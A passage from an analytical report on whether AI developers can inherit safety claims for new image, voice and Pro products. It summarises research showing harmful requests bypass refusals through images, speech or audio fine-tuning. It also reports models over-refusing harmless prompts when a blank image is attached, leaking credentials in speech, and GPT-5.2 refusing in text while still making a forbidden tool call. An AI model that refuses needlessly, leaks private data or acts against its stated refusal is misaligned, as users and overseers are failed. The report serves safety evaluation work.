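| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
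| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

Seven of the ten models refused harmful text in a picture about as often as typed requests. When the picture showed the subject itself, refusal rates fell by less than 10 points for four models and by 29 to 69 points for the other six.

The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B show how an inherited claim can be wrong. Their refusal rates in text differ by about one percentage point, so a developer who tested them only in text would have considered them equally cautious. But with harmful pictures, the thinking version refused only about half the time.

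These results may exaggerate the danger. Li and colleagues counted refusals, not harmful answers, and a picture conveys a request less exactly than a sentence does, so a model that didn't refuse could still have given a harmless answer. They also chose requests that models consistently refuse in text, which biases the comparison in favour of text.

Pictures can also cause needless refusals. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that attaching a blank image to 100 harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate from 12 to 63 per cent. On plainly neutral prompts, the rate stayed at 2 per cent. A developer who sees more refusals with images can't assume that the model has detected anything harmful in them. Nor do images always increase refusals. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), most models, including GPT-5, gave generic refusals more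 often to text alone than to text with images.

### Spoken requests

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of speech models in English and Chinese, using matching text and speech where the model accepted both. The models refused openly harmful requests almost as often in speech as in text. Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in speech, rejecting 92.1 per cent of requests in clear recordings and 82.5 per cent in English text.

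The results for privacy were very different. In one test, the researchers asked models to repeat, format or save credentials such as account numbers. In another, the requests concerned private facts that the model should not spread, such as someone's health. The table shows how often the models leaked the information.

| Leaks (per cent) | Credentials, text | Credentials, clear speech | Private facts, text | Private facts, clear speech |
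|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.9 | 77.7 | 8.0 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 89.8 | 38.8 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 72.6 | 69.5 | 35.6 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking version | 67.0 | 61.7 | 26.6 | 31.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | 66.8 | 62.9 | 25.1 | 14.4 |
| MiMo-Audio | 81.2 | 74.9 | 45.3 | 35.3 |
| MiMo-Audio, thinking version | 81.5 | 74.9 | 23.4 | 15.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that safeguards for credentials don't transfer reliably from text to speech, but only the two Gemini models of the seven tested leaked more in speech. The other five leaked slightly less, though they leaked about two-thirds or more of the credentials in text. Gemini 3 Pro had by far the best protection in text, and its protection fell the most in speech.

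Whether safety training in text carries over to speech matters for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Gemini 3.5 Audio, because both are based on Gemini 3 Pro and their own cards have no content-safety scores. The audio models may behave differently from Gemini 3 Pro, so its text scores are a poor substitute for testing them.

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) got less reassuring results on refusals in *RedVox*. They tested eight models in five languages with recordings of 26 people. The models gave unsafe or borderline answers most often when the harmful part of a request was spoken, at rates of 10 to 44 per cent depending on the model. Even adding silence or background noise to a typed request generally made the open models less safe, by up to 20 points for Voxtral.

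The two studies disagree partly because they tested different things. Savoldi and colleagues included stereotypes, which often led to borderline answers. They also paired their recordings with typed follow-ups. For example, a user might say that they needed to cheat a drug test and then type a request for tips. The model had to combine the two parts, so the results don't show how it would handle a request made entirely in speech.

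Voxtral and Phi-4-Multimodal did worst in *RedVox*, and *VoxSafeBench* covers neither. The three proprietary models in *RedVox*, including OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2, gave clearly unsafe answers at most 3.1 per cent of the time across all conditions. But 9.9 per cent of GPT-realtime-2's answers were safe only by accident, and this seems to have happened more often with non-native speakers of English.

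Developers rarely publish such tests. Savoldi and colleagues examined the documents for 38 speech models and found that only 11 had safety evaluations that stated which languages were tested.

There is also less evidence on combinations of text, images and sound. All eleven models tested in *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) were less safe with two kinds of input than with one, and even less safe with all three.

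### Risks that are not in the words

A harmless request can become risky depending on who says it. Wang and colleagues played models questions in a child's voice about tasks such as using a power drill. They wanted the models to notice that the speaker was a child and suggest getting an adult's help. GPT-4o-Audio answered directly every time, and Gemini 3 Pro did so 59.5 per cent of the time.

When asked whether a speaker was a child or an adult, Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 83.1 per cent of the time. It could usually adjust its answers to the speaker's age as well, doing so in 85 per cent of cases when the age was given in writing, but it did so in only 39.5 per cent when it had just the voice. The gap between recognising a child's voice and acting on it was wider for Qwen3-Omni, which recognised children's voices 90 per cent of the time but took them into account in 0.5 per cent of its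 answers.

Tests that convert harmful text prompts to speech, like OpenAI's for GPT-4o, would miss this problem. Using synthetic speech instead of real voices may matter less. Wang and colleagues used recordings of real people to repeat tests of four other situations, such as an angry speaker or a child in the background. The average scores changed by at most 3.2 points, though only three people made the recordings.

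### What happens when a text model learns to see or hear?

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares three older vision models with the language models they were built on. The table shows how often each resisted pornographic content.

| Resisted (per cent) | Language model, text | Vision model, text | Vision model, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 73.0 | 70.6 | 4.2 |
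| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 27.5 | 26.8 | 1.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 18.0 | 15.5 | 1.3 |

Training these models on images hardly changed how they responded to text, but almost none of their resistance to harmful text carried over to images with the same meaning.

Other models have also lost some of their original safety. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) found that safety declined during the training that adds vision, even when the training data was harmless. The training may have altered layers of the network that are important for safety. A developer who adds a modality has reason to repeat the text tests too.

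The effect of audio training on safety is hard to predict. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports training two models on the same harmless material, either as audio or as text. Audio Flamingo 3 usually became less safe after audio training and safer after text training. Text training usually harmed Qwen2.5-Omni's safety more than audio training did. In one comparison, harmful requests succeeded 16.35 per cent of the time after text training and 9.42 per cent after audio training.

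A specialised product can also be less safe than its parent. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI's text-to-speech model GPT-4o-mini-tts resisted harmful text less well than GPT-4o-mini-audio, the model it is built on. The parent refused to read out more than 80 per cent of the harmful text in one dataset, but that figure does not apply to the specialised model.

### Why might a model fail to refuse?

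In many vision models, an encoder turns a picture into numbers, and another component converts them into a form the language model can use. Safety training on text teaches the language model to refuse when its internal state has certain features. A picture of a bomb may give the model enough information to describe the bomb without producing the features that trigger a refusal.

Li and colleagues looked for these features in individual neurons, which are single values inside the network. In each model, they found between 48 and 130 neurons that helped to cause refusals of harmful text. When they fixed these neurons at their average values for harmless requests, refusals fell by 43 points on average for direct harmful requests and by 20 points when the harm was only in a picture. This suggests that the mechanism for refusing harmful text also contributes to refusing harmful images.

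The same search with harmful pictures found at most nine neurons in any model, and changing them had no consistent effect on a new set of pictures. The models may still have a safety mechanism for images. Li and colleagues found signs that it is spread across many more directions in the network than the mechanism for text.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct support. The researchers extracted the internal signal that harmful text produces and added it while a model processed risky combinations of text and images that it had failed to refuse. The model became more inclined to refuse, and signals from some layers affected risky requests more than harmless ones. The model evidently had the ability to refuse these requests, but the original input did not trigger it.

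The same idea could explain why the two audio models had opposite results. According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, the results differ because Audio Flamingo 3 represents sound far from the text that triggers refusals, while Qwen2.5-Omni represents it closer to that text.

However, a badly connected encoder cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues found the same difference between text and images in models that their developers describe as multimodal from the start. Some failures are also unrelated to the input. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), when GPT-5.2's instructions encouraged tool use, it refused 266 requests in text but also made the forbidden tool call in 211 of those cases.

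### Can more safety training restore refusals?

Safety training in the new modality can help a lot. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers requests to locate something in a picture, such as a person who fits a description. On one test set, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78 per cent of harmful requests to answer a question, but only 9.7 per cent of harmful requests to locate something. After safety training that included locating tasks, those rates rose to 92.9 and 96.5 per cent respectively. Needless refusals stayed at or below 5.3 per cent on the subjects covered in training.

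Other methods have made models far too cautious. The same paper cites results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which refused 21 per cent of a separate set of harmless requests before safety training and 64 or 95 per cent afterwards, depending on the method. A developer who reported only the refusal rate for harmful requests could present this training as a success.

*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* also found that safety training did not fully restore safety and caused needless refusals. It recommends merging model weights instead, because vision training and safety training have conflicting objectives.

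### Which models did better?

In 2024, *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* reported that open audio models complied with 69 per cent of harmful spoken requests on average, while Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with almost none. The newer open models in *VoxSafeBench* refused most such requests. The two studies used different requests, but the gap is large enough to suggest real progress.

It is unclear what made the better models safer. In the study by Li and colleagues, two of the four models that responded most safely to harmful pictures were multimodal from the start, and the other two were built by adding vision to a language model. Size mattered less than one might expect, since Qwen3-VL-8B did as well as the 32-billion-parameter version, though the smallest version did much worse. The amount and kind of safety training probably matter more, but developers rarely publish enough detail to check.

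Recognising harm seems to transfer better than refusing to help with it. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a model that only classifies content as safe or unsafe. It generally worked well on kinds of input it had not seen in training, and it scored about the same on audio with or without audio training (64.6 and 65.1 out of 100). By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash identified credentials as sensitive in 98 per cent of clear English recordings in *VoxSafeBench* but leaked them in 88.8 per cent of cases.

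This is a good argument for separate filters, which most of these studies leave out. The researchers usually ran open models on their own computers, without a product's safeguards. ChatGPT's filters, for example, may catch requests that the model fails to refuse. The results for commercial models come from the versions offered to developers, which may have different filters from the consumer apps.

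The studies are therefore better evidence about the claims a model inherits than about how often people see harmful answers in ChatGPT or Gemini. Filters that read only transcripts would do little to protect the child asking about a power drill. A company that builds its own product on an open model may have no filters unless it adds them.

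## When is it justified to inherit a safety claim?

Developers mostly rely on five arguments when they apply an old safety claim to a new product. Each is sound in some cases but depends on a premise for which developers often publish little evidence.

### The case for inheriting claims

Safety tests cost money and take up experts' time. Parv Mahajan and a co-author, two outside researchers, report in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) that running a single biology benchmark on one of OpenAI's Pro models cost them $6,000. OpenAI appears to have published eight safety documents in October and November 2026. Repeating every test for each document would probably have forced it to delay the launches or rush the tests.

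Repeating every test can also make an assessment worse. Specialists who rerun old hacking puzzles on a voice model have less time to check whether it clones voices. Results also vary slightly by chance between runs, and someone then has to investigate the differences. Readers can more easily find a new problem in three pages about a new feature than in 80 pages of mostly unchanged results.

These are good reasons to inherit some claims, but to decide whether a particular claim still holds, a reader has to assess the argument connecting the old test to the new product.

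### The underlying model is the same

1. The new product runs on a model that the developer has already tested.
2. Nothing else about the product materially increases the risk.
3. The developer found the tested model's risk acceptable.
4. Therefore, the new product's risk is acceptable.

The claim that nothing else increases the risk is usually the one to check. OpenAI has used this argument for its Pro models since at least o3-pro in June 2025, when it referred readers to the o3 card for safety details. But the extra parallel computation in a Pro model can greatly raise its success rate. If a model solves a problem in 20 per cent of attempts and can recognise a correct solution, ten independent attempts give it a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, chance of success, even though the underlying model is the same.

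OpenAI could reply that anyone can run the ordinary model ten times and pick the best answer, so a model that is safe to release should be safe in this setting too. That is a good reply if OpenAI gave the ordinary model a similar number of attempts when it tested it. Otherwise, OpenAI needs to run at least a few tests of the Pro version.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected when o3-pro came out without its own card. He argued that system cards exist because the model "isn't the only thing that matters". He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had better uses for its time, it should have said so. Zvi wanted to see o3-pro's own results on the charts, since they would presumably differ from o3's.

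Mahajan and his co-author raised the issue again after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 with a card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. They had noticed the gap by accident when they ran the $6,000 benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and saw a considerable gain. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mainly because OpenAI's filters also protected it. But they worried that researchers would underestimate what the best available systems could do.

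OpenAI has sometimes tested Pro separately, as it did for biology with GPT-5 Pro because the ordinary model was already close to the High threshold. Separate testing is sensible in such cases, since a small difference matters more near a threshold. The later gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on laboratory knowledge also shows that the Pro setting can affect results.

The argument is even weaker when the developer has trained the model further, as OpenAI did for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, because the two models no longer have the same weights.

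### A more capable model was below the threshold

1. The developer tested a more capable model and found it below the threshold for a particular danger.
2. The new model is less capable in general.
3. A model that is less capable in general is also less dangerous in this respect.
4. Therefore, the new model is below the threshold.

This argument worked fairly well for GPT-Live and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had already concluded that GPT-5.5, the more capable model, had no plausible chance of reaching High in that category. AI research consists largely of reasoning and programming, and a voice adds little to either, so a ranking of the models by general capability is a reasonable guide.

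OpenAI could not have used the same argument for biology or cybersecurity, because it treated GPT-5.5 as High in both, and a weaker model could still be High. Evidence that a new model is weaker than the flagship becomes less reassuring as flagship models become more dangerous.

General capability is a particularly poor guide to risk when the new modality adds an ability the stronger model lacks. For example, a speech model that can imitate voices convincingly is more dangerous for voice fraud than a text model that can't, even if the text model is excellent at mathematics and much more capable overall.

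Google DeepMind's conclusion about severe risks from Live Translate has the same problem. The company tested its "most generally capable" models, but tests of written answers cannot show whether a voice makes a message more manipulative.

A developer could support this kind of claim by running a short test of the specific danger on both models. It could also check whether general scores correctly predicted the danger in earlier specialised models. It would still have to separately test anything that only the new model can produce.

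### The system cannot do the dangerous thing

1. Severe harm of a certain kind requires a particular action, such as running code.
2. The new system cannot perform this action.
3. Users cannot easily supply the missing step themselves.
4. Therefore, the new system does not pose a severe risk of this kind.

The argument works well for Sora and cyberattacks. It is harder to make when a person or another program can easily supply the missing step, for example by running code that an image model has drawn. OpenAI used the argument for Images 2.0, but by September 2026 it was testing its next image models on cybersecurity tasks.

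The argument would have failed for biology, because an accurate picture could itself be the dangerous help.

A system's capabilities also change when developers connect it to other tools. In July 2026, OpenAI promised to reassess GPT-Live's cybersecurity safeguards before enabling more tools. OpenAI now explains in a guide for developers how to give the model behind GPT-Live a code interpreter, a command line and control of a computer.

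A caller can now start work that involves running code by talking to GPT-Live. GPT-Live still doesn't run the code itself, so OpenAI may not have thought a reassessment was needed. Its September announcement of the developer version doesn't mention one.

A developer that relies on this argument should therefore list the tools and output formats it considered, and have someone try to complete a harmful task by connecting the system to ordinary software. A claim about what the model can do alone is not enough if the product includes other components.

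### Another model handles the difficult requests

1. The new model passes dangerous requests to another model.
2. The other model gets enough of the conversation to recognise the danger.
3. The other model has adequate safeguards.
4. Therefore, the two models together are adequately safe.

Here, most of the uncertainty is about the hand-off. Suppose a voice model passes on 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and the text model behind it gives unsafe answers to 1 per cent of those. The voice model answers the remaining requests itself and gives unsafe answers to 20 per cent of them. These figures are invented, but the overall rate would be:

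0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

That rate is nearly twice the text model's, and just over half of the unsafe answers come from the few requests that never reached the text model.

*RADE* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that divide work between models. The router, which decides which model gets each request, may be good at predicting which model people prefer on average but still send the most serious cases to the cheapest model. The paper recommends testing the whole system on realistic requests, including attacks and high-severity cases.

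OpenAI did this to some extent in its content-safety tests of GPT-Live in ChatGPT, but not for severe risks.

The argument is much weaker for products that other companies build on GPT-Live. OpenAI lets them pair it with GPT-6 Astra or "a third-party model", and its OpenAI guide describes two arrangements:

- **OpenAI's system manages the hand-off.** GPT-Live supplies the context and calls an OpenAI model that the developer chooses. OpenAI suggests starting with GPT-6 Luna, which resists biology jailbreaks much less reliably than Astra.
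- **The developer's program manages the hand-off.** The work can go to any model or service. GPT-Live signals that it wants help, but the signal does not contain the user's words. The program has to work out the request from transcripts, which OpenAI warns may contain mistakes.

The guide also warns that interrupting the spoken conversation does not stop work in the background. A filter could therefore cut off a harmful answer while the other model continues the harmful task. OpenAI tells developers to block the action in their own programs. If they don't, the safeguards described in the card for ChatGPT don't reliably indicate what will happen.

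### The policy did not require new tests

1. The developer's policy requires new tests only after certain kinds of change.
2. This change was not of that kind.
3. The policy covers every change that could materially increase the risk.
4. Therefore, the old verdict still holds.

Without the claim about what the policy covers, this argument shows only that the developer followed its own rules. The 2025 footnote on GPT-4o's image generation had this weakness, since OpenAI's policy at the time had no specific clause on new features.

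Anthropic voluntarily ran severe-risk tests on Claude Opus 4.1, and most results in its addendum matched those for the previous model, which is better evidence for the argument. Other developers could voluntarily test a sample of changes that don't trigger tests. If they repeatedly found nothing important, they would have good reason to trust their triggers.

Many triggers are also vague. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) criticises governance frameworks for using terms such as "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining when a developer must disclose a change or test again. It proposes three kinds of trigger, based on changes in capability, drift in behaviour, and changes to components. A component trigger could have covered GPT-4o's image generator even if nobody expected the model's knowledge to change.

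### Ratings and safeguards need different evidence

A developer can inherit a capability rating, such as "below High in biology", or a safeguard, such as a filter for biological content, but evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

| | Capability rating | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| What has to remain true | The new system gives no more dangerous help than the old one | The protection works on the new system's inputs and outputs |
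| Useful evidence | Tests of dangerous abilities with refusals switched off or accounted for | Attacks on the complete product in every new mode |
| Evidence that doesn't help much | A high refusal rate | A low score on a capability test |
| Likely mistake | The old tests miss help that only the new modality can give | The old filter misses harmful material in the new form |

An inherited rating below High needs stronger evidence than an inherited High rating, because if the lower rating is wrong, a dangerous model could be left without the protection it needs.

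Inherited safeguards can also change between launches. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since February. A statement that a new model has "the same safeguards" is therefore unclear unless OpenAI specifies which version of the safeguards it means.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that detect cyber abuse from the model's activations, the internal signals it produces while processing a request. Another model may represent the same request differently, so a developer should retest such a classifier on each new model, even if the classifier is unchanged.

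The problem is greater for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that safety properties "do not automatically transfer to derivatives". Its proposed checklist covers whether the developer repeated safety tests after distillation or preference tuning (training a model on judgements about which answers are better), compared the result with the base model, and looked for any decline in safety.

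### Which version did the developer test?

Even a good argument for inheritance fails if the parent model in use is not the one the company tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models to developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They tried to match each company's latest safety document to the model that customers receive.

Seven companies published numerical safety results, and six compared versions, but none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model in use was the one the document described. The researchers scored companies out of 37 for transparency about changes after release. The average was 16.4, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

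A model's public name can stay the same while the model changes. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name deepseek-chat while replacing the model behind it several times. Only two of the nine companies published a central list showing which dated version each general name currently referred to.

Terms of service at six companies also restricted benchmarking, or restricted competitive uses in a way that might discourage outsiders from checking for themselves.

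The scores depend partly on one person's judgement, although a co-author checked the evidence. The study shows that customers have to trust that companies haven't secretly replaced the models they had tested, but it doesn't show that any company has done so.

Sometimes an outside test result is itself inherited from a slightly different version of the model. SecureBio, a non-profit research group, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for biological risk. OpenAI reports in the system card that these differed slightly from the released model and that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the final version. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch.

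### Chains of equivalence in medicine

US regulation of medical devices shows how inherited claims can build up over time. Many devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed one, known as the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers can often do this without a new clinical trial.

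The predicate may itself have been cleared as equivalent to an older device. *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) traced these chains for 61 vaginal mesh implants and found that they led back to two products, a mesh from 1985 and a sling from 1996. It found no clinical trial evidence for any of the 61 at the time of clearance. Randomised trials appeared a median of five years later.

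The sling's manufacturer had recalled it in 1999. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling mesh for vaginal repair of prolapse, because they had not shown that it was reasonably safe and effective. This case shows that a series of comparisons can continue for decades without anyone testing whether the original product was a good standard. It doesn't show how well 510(k) clearance works in general, because it covers only one notorious group of products.

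OpenAI's image generators have a short chain of this kind. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 traces the safety stack to the one for Images 2.0, which leads back to Images 1.5, whose card is missing. But OpenAI tested both later stacks with difficult prompts, so its evidence for them does not depend on the chain alone.

AI developers have less excuse than medical device makers for a long chain of inherited safety claims, because they can run many safety tests in hours or days, while a clinical trial can take years. They also face less outside scrutiny, since a regulator reviews a 510(k) claim before the device goes on sale, but usually nobody outside the company has to approve an addendum.

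The EU's rule on reference models has the same weakness as the American system, since both accept some older products that never passed the current assessment. But the EU rule at least provides a remedy when a reference model loses its safe status.

### A checklist for an addendum

A developer could give readers most of what they need by answering four questions about each important inherited claim. The example shows how OpenAI might have answered them for GPT-Live and AI self-improvement.

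| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| **What did we inherit?** Say whether it is a capability rating, a refusal result or a safeguard. | A capability rating: no plausible chance of reaching High in AI self-improvement. |
| **From which version?** Give the exact model or safeguard version, the date of the tests and a link to the results. | The final pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, as described in the card of 23 April 2026. OpenAI would need to add exact version names. |
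| **On what ground?** State the argument and the evidence for its most doubtful premise. | The voice models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI would need to name the evaluations, give both models' scores, and ideally add a short test of AI research tasks without delegation. |
| **What would void the claim?** List the changes that would require new tests. | More training in programming, direct access to code tools, a score close to GPT-5.5's on research tasks, or a higher rating for GPT-5.5. |

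OpenAI's promise to reassess GPT-Live's cybersecurity safeguards partly answers the last question. It would be easier to check if OpenAI said whether the promise covers tools that developers connect through another model.
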